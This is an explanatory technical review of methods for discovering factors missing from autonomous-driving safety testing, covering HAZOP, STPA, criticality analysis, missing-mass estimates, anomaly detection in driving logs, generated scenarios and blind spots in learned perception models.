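An estimate from last year's recordings applies to next year only if traffic stays the same. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) emphasise that nobody knows the true distribution of operating conditions. Developers infer it from data that may be scarce, biased or out of date. The researchers therefore calculate a range, instead of a single number, for how far a set of test scenarios differs from real traffic.

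The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest amount by which the probability of any group of categories differs between them. It therefore limits how much the missing mass, the total probability of the categories absent from the record, can change from one to the other. If the missing mass is 0.5% in the recorded traffic, and the distance between that traffic and the traffic in a new city is 0.05, the missing categories could make up as much as 5.5% of events in the new city.

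This distance is hard to measure when some of the categories are unknown. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate their method with five factors, such as weather and road type, that have two values each. This gives 32 categories, all listed from the start. Their range accounts for uncertainty about how common each listed category is, but not for the possibility that the list is missing a category.

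### Unseen but safe, seen but unsafe

A new category isn't necessarily dangerous. A car that has never encountered a parade float may simply stop behind it. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote ISO 21448 as requiring evidence, "with sufficient confidence", that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The missing mass covers all unknown scenarios, including the harmless ones. The quantity that matters is

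P(unseen and unsafe) = missing mass × P(unsafe | unseen).

With a missing mass of 0.5% and a hypothetical failure rate of 2% in new categories, failures in those categories make up 0.01% of all events, or one in 10,000. But no one can measure the 2% from a record that contains none of these categories. Without further evidence, the only safe assumption is 100%, which gives an upper limit of 0.5% of all events. For a car that encounters 100 events a day, this limit allows one failure every two days, which is too high to help anyone decide whether to approve the car.

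*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the best case for such a limit. If a fuzzing campaign has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the probability that a generated input will expose one, because the first error would itself be a new category. This argument fails in traffic if engineers sort scenarios only by situation. School buses were already a familiar category for Waymo when its August 2025 update made some cars drive past them, so a list of situations would have shown nothing missing.

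If the automated system itself drove through all 10,000 events without a failure, the team doesn't need categories. If the events are also independent, the 0.03% limit for 10,000 failure-free random tests applies, which is much tighter than 0.5%. The missing mass is more useful when the recordings are of human drivers, or when the team wants to know how much of real traffic its scenario catalogue leaves out.

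A developer can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to failures instead of situations. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly all the kinds found in testing occur only once. Dividing the number of kinds that occurred once by the miles driven gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, which is the correct rate. With 100 kinds, almost every kind occurs several times and the estimate is close to zero. A developer could therefore use its failure log to tell which case it is in, provided the log also includes failures that ended harmlessly.

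The developer would still have to decide which failures count as the same kind. Waymo had at least 18 incidents at closed freeway lanes between May and November 2026. They add nothing to the estimate if they all count as one kind, but they add 18 if every arrangement of cones and signs counts as its own kind.

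## How can analysis find missing factors before a failure?

Engineers can look for missing factors by asking a fixed set of questions about every part of a system and writing down whatever the answers bring up. Unlike an estimate of the unseen share of traffic, this method can identify specific factors. Because the questions are open-ended, they can also turn up factors that nobody has recorded, which a taxonomy used as a checklist can't do.

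### Guide words

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1970s to examine chemical plants, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team of specialists from different disciplines divides the plant into parts and lists the quantities that matter in each, such as flow, pressure and temperature. The team then combines every quantity with every guide word from a short list that includes "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For a valve, "more" and "flow" together mean that too much liquid comes through. The team records the possible causes, consequences and countermeasures for each combination that makes sense in a worksheet.

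The team looks for deviations from the intended behaviour, so the worksheet can include hazards that arise without anything breaking. This suits SOTIF well. In the cut-in, one quantity is the other car's movement into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Guide word | Possible meaning | Factor to add to the search |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car signals but stays in its lane | Indicator without a lane change |
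| Late | The indicator comes on after the car has crossed the line | Timing of the indicator |
| Part of | The car stops halfway across the line | Final lateral position |
| Reverse | The car goes back to its own lane | Aborted lane change |
| Other than | A motorcycle moves over instead of a car | Type of vehicle |
| As well as | Something else enters the lane with the car | Trailer, lost load, ice from the roof |

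None of these factors is among the original three parameters. The last row leads to the sheet of ice when the team asks what could enter the lane along with the car. Someone suggests a trailer, someone else a badly secured load, and a third person remembers driving behind a snow-covered van. The team turns the worksheet entry into two new parameters, the size of the sheet and the moment it comes loose, and the simulator has to be able to model a loose object. The guide word only prompted the question, so a team that has never driven in winter might think of the trailer but not the ice.

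The guide words also have to fit the system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) used a version of HAZOP for software, in which the guide word "value" meant that data had the wrong value, and extended the word to cover physical output, such as a robot pressing too hard. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results become questionable if a team has too many or too few guide words, or if it draws the boundary of the study badly.

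The work grows quickly if a team wants to examine combinations of deviations. Applying 17 guide words to the 22 factors from the six-layer exercise gives 374 single deviations, which take about 31 hours to examine at five minutes each. Pairing deviations from different factors gives 66,759 cases, which would take almost three years of full-time meetings. HAZOP is therefore better at adding factors to a search than at finding dangerous combinations, which an optimiser can look for afterwards.

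### Nine hundred ways to mislead a camera

In 2015, *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applied guide words to computer vision. It modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm interprets the image. It divided this chain into seven parts with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium and the texture of an object. Pairing the parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. The list took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

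For example, "no" combined with "texture" describes a plain surface such as a white wall. A stereo algorithm calculates distance by matching points between two camera images, and a plain surface has no points it can match. If identical objects stand in a regular row, the algorithm may match an object in one image with its neighbour in the other.

Analysts can then use the list to check which hazards a test dataset covers. Six experts reviewed it for stereo vision, judged 289 entries relevant and ruled out 552. They couldn't decide on another 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three widely used datasets.

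| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the street scenes lacked about three quarters of the relevant hazards. Many of the missing hazards involved several light sources, the medium or the sensor. A developer who tested only on these images would have had no results for those hazards. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) applied an improved checklist to five datasets and still found test cases that none of them covered.

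Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards affect performance by marking the affected areas in the images and running six stereo algorithms. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole image. The KITTI figures are less reliable because many of the true distances were missing. The results are good evidence that the experts can recognise difficult images. The test doesn't cover hazards that were absent from all the datasets, and it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the list.

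### Following the control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is built around commands and feedback. It goes back to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*).

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that lead to them, such as too little distance to the car ahead. Next it draws the control structure. In the cut-in, the driving software commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and cameras and radar send information about the surroundings back to the software. The team then takes each command and considers four ways in which it can be unsafe:

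- The command is missing when the car needs it.
- The software gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the team looks for causes of each unsafe control action and writes a constraint to prevent it.

One unsafe control action is commanding braking too late while a slower car is moving into the lane. The team can trace its causes backwards around the control loop. The software may have predicted that the other car would stay in its lane because dirt on the lens made the camera register the sideways movement late. Neither the original search nor the six layers included dirt. At 100 km/h and a gap of 30 m, the cars missed each other by about 11 m, and they come 11.1 m closer every second until braking begins. Dirt that delays detection by just over a second therefore causes a collision in this case.

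Tracing the loop forwards leads to worn brakes, a heavy load and a slippery road, all of which reduce braking even when the command comes on time. The software may stop braking too soon because the other car keeps slowing down after the lane change, a possibility the original search also excluded.

The sheet of ice is harder to find with STPA because nobody commands it. STPA is better at finding factors that involve people and organisations. If the diagram of a robotaxi includes the remote assistant, the team has to consider what happens when the assistant gives permission to drive on at the wrong moment, as happened beside the school bus in Austin in January 2026. The team would not consider this case if the diagram contained only the car.

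### From a suspicion to a causal model

HAZOP and STPA can leave a team with hundreds of suspected factors and no measurement of how much each one matters in traffic. The German research project VVM, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, tried to measure this through criticality analysis. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. A criticality phenomenon is a factor, or combination of factors, associated with higher criticality.

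A team starts with a phenomenon suggested by experts or data, such as reduced road friction. It defines the phenomenon precisely enough to recognise it in recordings, chooses a measure of danger and checks whether the two are correlated. If they are, the team draws a diagram of the causes and effects, compares it with data and revises it. The result is a catalogue of phenomena, each with a causal model, from which engineers can derive test scenarios and safety rules.

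The method assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that all of them leave traces in the data as it grows. Neurohr (2021) calls these assumptions finiteness and completeness. *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* (Schoenawa and Neurohr) describes a search of 12,997 urban accidents in Germany for 166 candidate phenomena. Only 94 accidents, fewer than 1%, showed none of them. The median accident had six, and one fatal accident had 16, including rain, darkness, dark clothing and reduced friction.

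This result supports finiteness less strongly than it appears to, because some of the phenomena are as general as "intersection" and "speed". A crash caused by falling ice at an intersection would still count as showing a known phenomenon. The researchers had also selected the phenomena for their relevance to human traffic, so the result is little evidence about factors that affect only cameras or radar. The evidence for completeness is limited too, because the researchers could identify only 116 of the 166 candidates in the database. The other 50 may well have contributed to some of these accidents without leaving a searchable record.

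Reduced friction came sixth in the project's risk ranking, with 203 injury accidents per billion kilometres. That is about a quarter of all accidents, but the ranking doesn't account for how common slippery roads are. If a quarter of urban driving is on slippery roads, friction has no association with accidents. If the share is only 5%, the accident rate on slippery roads is about six times the rate elsewhere.

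Even a real association can misstate a factor's effect if that factor tends to occur with another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of cut-ins by day on dry roads are critical, 2% by day on slippery roads, 3% at night on dry roads and 4% at night on slippery roads. Slipperiness adds one percentage point both by day and at night. But if 80% of the cut-ins on slippery roads and only 20% of those on dry roads happen at night, the overall rates are 3.6% and 1.4%, so slipperiness appears to add 2.2 points, 1.2 of which are due to darkness.

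Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, use the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate the two. (Koopmann is not the Koopman who wrote about edge cases.) For a phenomenon X, a measure of danger Y and a suitable set of other variables S,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, S = s) · P(S = s), taken over all values s.

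The term do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, as when a test engineer wets the road instead of waiting for rain. The causal diagram determines which variables belong in S. For friction, which counts as "reduced" at a coefficient of 0.4 or less, one suitable set S has nine variables, including tyre type, pressure and temperature. The six-layer exercise produced none of these, so drawing the causes of one known factor can reveal several unlisted ones.

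Koopmann and colleagues haven't fitted the friction model to data, and they restricted it to situations where no other vehicle influences the ego vehicle. It therefore doesn't yet apply to a cut-in. A wrong diagram can also give correct frequencies. In a small example of theirs, an expert's model had the wrong causes of heavy rain but reproduced its frequency exactly, and only comparing the dependencies between variables revealed the mistake.

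An analysis that defines a phenomenon by a threshold also misses cases that fall just short of it. When Westhofen and colleagues searched drone recordings, their software didn't report strong braking in a conflict between a car and a hidden pedestrian because the deceleration stayed just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s².

### How much does an analysis miss?

A year's work by nine experts did not produce a final version of the vision checklist. By 2022 it had grown from 947 entries to 1,470, according to *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). Some of the additions may be more specific versions of old entries, because Zendel and colleagues encouraged users to add those.

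Two teams that analyse the same system separately can estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards and the other 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 50 are probably about half of all that exist, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

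The result depends on how the teams decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues, who compare analyses by different language models, found that an early version of their tool reported 100% disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching entries by shared words worked better, and matching them by meaning raised agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points. If the two teams in the example matched only 15 of their 30 shared hazards, they would estimate a total of 200 hazards and conclude that 105 were missing.

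The more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. They may also start from the same model of the system. If neither diagram includes the remote assistant, neither team will list a wrong answer from the assistant as a hazard, and their close agreement will be falsely reassuring. Having the second team draw its own diagram probably helps more than having it repeat the analysis with the first team's.

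### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes, so it could serve as an additional team. The largest recent test gives reasons for caution. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified engineers from industrial projects and gave nine models the same scenarios. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car that accelerates without a command, so they fall under ISO 26262 rather than SOTIF.

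The models were good at naming the people at risk but often left out slippery surfaces, curves, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. The best score for reproducing the chain of events in its context was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario printed with the example includes the distance but not the slope, so only the missing distance is clearly the model's error. Still, a model that drops factors from the description it receives is unlikely to find new ones reliably.

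The models did worse at rating the risk. Under ISO 26262, ratings run from A to D, or none if ordinary quality management is enough. The best F1 score, averaged over the ratings, was 0.261, and a simple set of rules beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the engineers had assigned a rating, the models wrongly gave none in 14.9% of cases. That rose to 41.0% when they were prompted to write out their reasoning first.

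Tetteh and colleagues had models carry out STPA. Their software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. This prevents the model from skipping combinations, but a controller that it left out of the diagram has no slots. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

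In another test, the models analysed the tool itself, and the researchers used a keyword search to count how many of their own 21 principles for safe analysis appeared in the output. A stronger pair of models recovered 18, and a weaker pair 12. The keyword search agreed only moderately with a language model that judged the same texts. Newer models may miss far fewer principles, but the test covers only those that the researchers had thought of.

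In a search like the one for the cut-in, a model's wrongly dismissing a hazard is much worse than its suggesting a far-fetched one, because an engineer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, but a dismissed hazard may never get a parameter. A team can therefore let a model add rows to the worksheet, but a person should decide which ones to delete.

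## How can driving data and generated scenarios reveal missing factors?

A guide word leads to a missing factor only if someone using it thinks of that factor. Recordings from real roads contain the effects of every factor present, including those nobody has listed, so engineers can also use them to find what a search has left out.

### Equal parameters, different outcomes

Suppose two cars in a fleet run the same software and record cut-ins with the same ego speed (100 km/h), gap (40 m) and lateral speed. One car's miss distance is 21 m and the other's is 7 m. The three parameters can't explain the difference, so another factor must have differed.

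At first, an omitted factor looks like random noise. If Y is the miss distance, X the parameters and Z the omitted factor, the variance of Y among cut-ins with the same X is

Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, Z) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X).

The first term is the average scatter that would remain if the team knew Z, and the second is the scatter that Z causes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, 6% of cut-ins happen on slippery roads and everything else causes a standard deviation of 1 m. The slippery surface adds 14.4 m to the braking distance in this example, so the variance is 1 + 0.06 × 0.94 × 14.4², or about 12.7 m² instead of 1 m². *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) proves that if the remaining scatter is the same for every value of Z, leaving Z out never reduces the variance, and increases it wherever Z shifts the expected outcome.

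This signal comes mainly from real driving. A simulator that holds friction constant returns the same miss distance every time, so repeating the run reveals nothing about friction. When repeated simulations do give different results, the test equipment is often the cause. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 repeats of one simulation differed even without sensor noise, partly because computation times varied. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that they might pass on one run and fail on the next.

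Researchers sometimes delete flaky tests, which can give different results when repeated unchanged, but this can discard evidence of a missing factor. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot for which identical tests can end differently, partly because its neural network's running time varies and messages arrive late. A robot in service can have the same delays, so computing time may be an omitted factor. A team can check this by deliberately slowing the computer.

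### Recovering friction from the logs

No two cut-ins on real roads have exactly equal parameters, so the team fits a model that predicts the miss distance from the three parameters and looks at the residuals, the observed distances minus the predicted ones. If the residuals change systematically with ego speed or gap, the model may have the wrong form. If they differ widely among cut-ins with nearly the same parameters, a factor is probably missing.

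Suppose 94 of 100 cut-ins have residuals within 2 m of zero, while in the other six the cars came much closer than predicted. How the shortfall changes with closing speed is a clue to the missing factor. The table compares a road that limits deceleration to 2.5 m/s² with a dirty lens that delays braking by 1.3 seconds on a dry road.

| Closing speed | Extra distance on a slippery road | Extra distance with a 1.3 s delay |
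|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3.6 m | 7.2 m |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 14.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 32.4 m | 21.7 m |

Weak braking adds distance in proportion to the square of the closing speed, whereas a delay adds distance in direct proportion to the speed. If the six shortfalls grow with the square of the closing speed, the team should check the brakes, the tyres and the road before the sensors.

Next, the team searches the logs for a variable that separates the six cut-ins from the rest. It might find that the wipers were on in all six. But if the car logs 200 on/off signals and each is on half the time, any one of them has a 1 in 64 chance of being on in all six, so about three signals would match by coincidence. The team needs new recordings to rule this out. Even if the match holds up, wipers don't make the car take longer to stop, so they can only be a sign of something else. Wheel slip during braking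 is closer to the cause, and a braking test on a wetted track can confirm that the missing variable is friction.

If the cars never logged friction, wheel slip or anything else related to the surface, no logged variable separates the two groups. The residuals still show that a factor is missing, but they don't identify it. The team can match the time and place of each cut-in with weather records, or watch the video.

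Statistics can sometimes correct for an unlogged variable. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), Foster, Hierons and colleagues estimated how much computing time CARLA needs per simulated second. The numbers of pedestrians and other cars affect both computing time and simulated time, but CARLA doesn't log them. The researchers therefore used route length as an "instrument", a variable that affects computing time only through simulated time. They divided route length's effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time and got 4.47 seconds for one driving system. After they changed the code to record the missing numbers, the estimate was 4.52 seconds.

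This comparison is weak evidence for the method, because ignoring the missing numbers also gave 4.52. The method relies on a diagram of causes, so someone has to suspect the hidden variable first.

A factor that never varied leaves no odd residuals. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (2017) offers a test for this case based on units. If the miss distance depended only on the gap and the speeds, the speeds could enter the formula only as ratios, since nothing else would cancel the seconds in their units. Halving every speed would then leave the miss distance unchanged. But in the simple calculation for a dry road and a gap of 30 m, halving every speed raises the miss distance from 11 m to 23 m. A quantity that involves time must therefore be missing, which suggests the reaction time and the maximum deceleration, and through the deceleration, friction. The test can't identify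 the missing quantity, and it can't detect a factor without units, such as the type of the other vehicle.

### Looking for unusual recordings

Residuals are useful only when the team has an outcome to predict. With novelty detection, the team can search for unusual recordings whether or not anything went wrong. Software cuts the driving into short segments, encodes each one as a list of numbers and scores how unusual it is. People then review the highest-scoring segments. The score can be the distance to the most similar ordinary segments, or it can be a reconstruction error. In the second case, a neural network compresses each segment into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and the error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This error is large for segments unlike those the network trained on.

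In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) applied novelty detection to 100 hours of test drives in Europe. They summarised each six-second segment by features such as the change in speed, rain, image blur, collision risk and whether the road was dry, wet or snow-covered. Fifty neural networks with random weights transformed these features. An algorithm then split the data at random until each segment was alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual segments. Each segment's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits and c is a constant that depends on the sample size. The score approaches 1 for the most unusual segments.

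Le and colleagues evaluated the scores using rules for what should count as anomalous, such as hard braking on a wet road. Of the 100 segments with the highest scores, 84 matched the rules, compared with 12 of 100 random segments. They describe this as detecting 84% of the anomalies, but 84% is the share of the top 100 that matched the rules. In another comparison, the rules picked out 550 segments, and the top 100 can contain at most 18% of those. The share of all anomalies that the scores detected is unknown because nobody labelled the full 100 hours.

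The 16 segments that matched no rule are the most interesting for finding omitted factors, because an unlisted factor could only be among them. The evaluation nevertheless counts them as normal. The published examples from the video review show a slippery road, a blurred image and a car that changed lanes without signalling, all of which are familiar.

False alarms limit how much of a fleet's data people can review. *LARAD* (2026) detects unexpected objects in road images, with a false-positive rate of 2.51% at 95% recall on one benchmark. This rate is per pixel, but suppose a detector achieved the same rates on whole events. If a fleet recorded a million events a day and ten were new, reviewers would have to pick out nine or ten of them from about 25,000 false alarms.

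### Why positions and speeds aren't enough

The choice of features limits a novelty detector, just as the choice of parameters limits a search. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) uses 28,982 five-second scenes from a 640 m stretch of American freeway. Its network receives only the positions and speeds of a car and up to six neighbours, and predicts the second half of each scene from the first. The method treats a large prediction error as a sign of an anomaly.

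It identified 388 anomalies that time to collision and simpler statistics had missed, including cars that braked in response to another car's sideways drift. These finds are useful, but all are patterns of movement. The researchers set the share of scenes that would count as anomalous, 15% in the main analysis, so the number flagged doesn't measure how much novelty the data contained. The score was only modestly linked to danger, with a rank correlation of −0.24 with the shortest time to collision.

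Two scenes with the same positions and speeds get the same score from such a detector, even if one took place on a road surface that was new to the detector. The surface can affect the score only by changing how the cars move, and that change may not stand out. In the slippery cut-in, the ego vehicle slows at 2.5 m/s² instead of 6, which looks like gentle, ordinary braking. A detector would need images, tyre data or temperatures to register the surface itself.

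### Searching logs by description

Engineers can also search recordings by describing a scenario in a sentence. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) builds on RefAV, in which a language model turns the sentence into a short program made from 28 ready-made functions. The program runs on the tracks of detected objects, so it can find a truck that cuts off a car but not a detail that the tracks omit, such as a yellow raincoat. *SMc2f* therefore first compares the sentence with the camera images. With either method, someone has to write the sentence, so engineers can't search for a factor they haven't thought of, such as a sheet of ice.

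A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can instead describe whatever is in the picture. In *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), a detector lists possible objects, several vision-language models check the list against the images, and another model settles disagreements. On 108 frames, the system found 96.6% of the features that people had tagged, but only 75% of the tagged road debris. Of the system's own tags, 71.2% were correct. Guillen-Perez selected those frames for bad weather, roadworks and vulnerable road users, so false alarms would probably be more common in ordinary driving.

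In one case, the system correctly described a wheelchair user in its reasoning but misfiled the person under "cyclist in lane" because the database had no category for wheelchair users. Guillen-Perez calls this "taxonomy coercion". An engineer who later searched the database would find another cyclist and miss the discovery. A free-text field for whatever doesn't fit the categories would prevent this.

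Filters can discard new factors too. For the *nuReasoning* dataset (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rated driving clips for difficulty and sorted them into predefined long-tail types. Experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips that scored 5 or more out of 10. They didn't review lower-scoring clips, so the figure doesn't show how many the model missed. The dataset also includes an unusual event only if it changed what the car did, for example by making it brake. This is sensible for a dataset about driving decisions, but it excludes cases where the car should have reacted and didn't.

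The choice of model also affects the result. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), three language models estimated a 5% to 10% chance that one odd scene was anomalous, while a fourth estimated 90%.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) sorts failures into groups without preset categories. One model explains each failure from video, and another groups the explanations and sets aside any that don't fit. For an indoor robot that steered by camera, the groups included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. Extra training data from such places cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, whereas the same amount of data from random places cut it only to 34%. Researchers had already identified several of these causes by hand, which suggests that the method works but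 doesn't show that it finds causes nobody knew. The explanations also need checking, since for real robot arms they matched the experts' only 57% of the time.

### From dashcams and crash reports to simulations

Dashcams record far more places than any test fleet. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned 4,244 dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 American cities into simulations. They used street-level photographs with known locations to work out the scale and position of each scene, then added the cones, barriers and vehicles in 3D. To check the simulations, they replayed the original drives on an independent map. Each driver had got through safely, so a low driving score suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map.

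Only 2,201 scenes passed. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a scene wrong, and the check may well remove some of the strangest layouts, because those are most likely to conflict with a map. The scenes that passed were still hard for planners, the software that chooses a car's path. The best planner scored 57.5 out of 100, and those that relied on learning alone scored between 17.7 and 32.7.

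The videos contained arrangements of cones and lanes that a designer might not have thought of. But the planners received the exact position of every object, as in Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator, so glare or an unfamiliar type of cone can be clearly visible in the video without affecting the result.

Crash reports can also reveal missing factors. A police officer can describe ice falling from a van's roof even if no scenario list includes it. But the report rarely gives the exact positions and speeds that a simulation needs, so someone has to estimate them.

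### Generating scenarios beyond a fixed list

A scenario grammar replaces the fixed list of parameters with rules for building scenes. For example, the rules might allow a vehicle to carry any number of attachments, define an attachment as a trailer, a bicycle or a roof load, and allow any attachment to come loose. Together they can produce a cut-in in which a roof load falls off, even if no one wrote that scenario down. The grammar can vary the number and arrangement of objects, which three fixed parameters can't, but it can only use elements in its vocabulary, so it can't produce ice if ice was left out.

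Generative models learn from recordings and produce new traffic that resembles them, so they are good at varying recorded situations but poor at producing anything the recordings lack. Language models draw on text about many subjects besides traffic. If an engineer asks one what could fall off a car in January, it could well suggest ice. To test that suggestion, the simulator needs an object that slides, breaks and flies like a sheet of ice.

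We don't yet know whether such scenarios are realistic. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no standard measures of scenario quality. It also warns that a scenario from a language model can read well but include movements no vehicle could make. A physics check can reject those scenarios, but it can't show how often the physically possible ones happen. A team that adds every possible object to its search will spend most of its time on things its cars will never meet.

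Adding new elements to scenarios can expose weaknesses in driving systems. The Fail2Drive benchmark compares standard simulated scenarios with ones that contain additions such as animals and fully blocked roads. *BLUE* (2026) reports that one driving system's success rate fell from 39.1% to 31.4% on the altered scenarios, and another's fell from 36.3% to 27.6%. But Ghosh and colleagues note that people created these scenarios by hand.

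Most published results for mining and generation show new values and combinations of known factors, partly because of how researchers measure success. Measuring recall requires labels for categories that someone has already named, so a method gets no credit for finding something outside them. A fairer test would hide a known factor. For example, researchers could remove every mention of road surface from the rules and labels, keep the images and wheel data, and check whether the method still leads reviewers to identify road surface as a factor.

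### From one odd event to a parameter

A reviewer who finds the slippery cut-in has to turn a single recording into a variable that the search can use. A variable for rain would miss ice and wet leaves, while one for friction would miss the effect of rain on the camera, so the team may need both. The recording gives only one friction coefficient, about 0.25, which corresponds to its deceleration limit of 2.5 m/s². The range should come from physics and the operational design domain, and might run from 0.1 for ice to the 1.0 in Regulation 157's reference model. The team also has to choose a functional form, because a road that turns icy halfway through braking is different from one that is slippery throughout. To estimate risk, it needs to know how often each value occurs at different speeds.

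The simplest check is to rerun the same concrete scenarios with two values of the new parameter. The result depends on which scenarios are rerun. At an ego speed of 100 km/h and a gap of 60 m, the simple calculation gives a pass on both surfaces, and a team that tested only that case would conclude that friction doesn't matter. The verdict changes for gaps between 18.6 and 33 m, which make up 26% of the searched range.

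Foster and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a factor that few people would list, the model of the tested car. They replaced a Lincoln saloon with a tiny BMW Isetta and ran the same routes. For two learned driving systems that had trained only in the Lincoln, the infraction score fell by about 0.11, on a scale where 1 means no infraction and 0.5 means hitting a pedestrian. The estimates were similar when each car drove a different half of the routes, so a team may not need perfectly matched runs to see that an added factor matters.

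A team with many candidate factors can rank them. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, start with 61 features and select those that best separate safe from unsafe runs. None of the 61 describes dirt on a sensor or a load on a roof. Another measure is based on how a model's predictions change when a variable is left out. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019) calls this "relevance by omission".

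The team can also recheck the recordings with friction added to the model. The predicted miss distance for the odd cut-in should drop from 21 m to about 7 m, and the other large residuals should shrink too. If only four of the six large residuals disappear, friction was one missing factor and there is probably another.

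## How are blind spots in learned perception models found?

The yellow raincoat in Koopman's example doesn't change how anyone moves, and a human driver would have no trouble with it. Engineers can find factors that affect only a neural network by collecting the network's errors and looking for what the images have in common.

### Confident and wrong

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually with a confidence score for each answer. An unknown unknown is an error with a high score, so developers cannot spot it from the output. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) contrast this with a known unknown, an error with a low score. Unknown unknowns that share a feature form a blind spot.

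*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training images are black, and all the cats are white or brown, so the model may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Quality checks often start with the answers that have the lowest confidence scores, because errors are most common there. A driving system may also ask a remote assistant for help when its scores are low. Attenberg and colleagues write that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". Both precautions miss wrong answers that have high scores.

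Random checks find confident errors, but very slowly. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a filter correctly classifies 95% of the pages that contain it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the filter misses one. To find that one, reviewers have to read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones the filter flagged by mistake.

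### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues designed a game that paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web pages that they expected a filter for offensive content to misjudge. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing the filter's answer immediately. Workers then concentrated on harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and disputing every answer. The final design had a separate task for offensive pages that the filter had passed, and payment increased with the filter's confidence, up to 50 cents.

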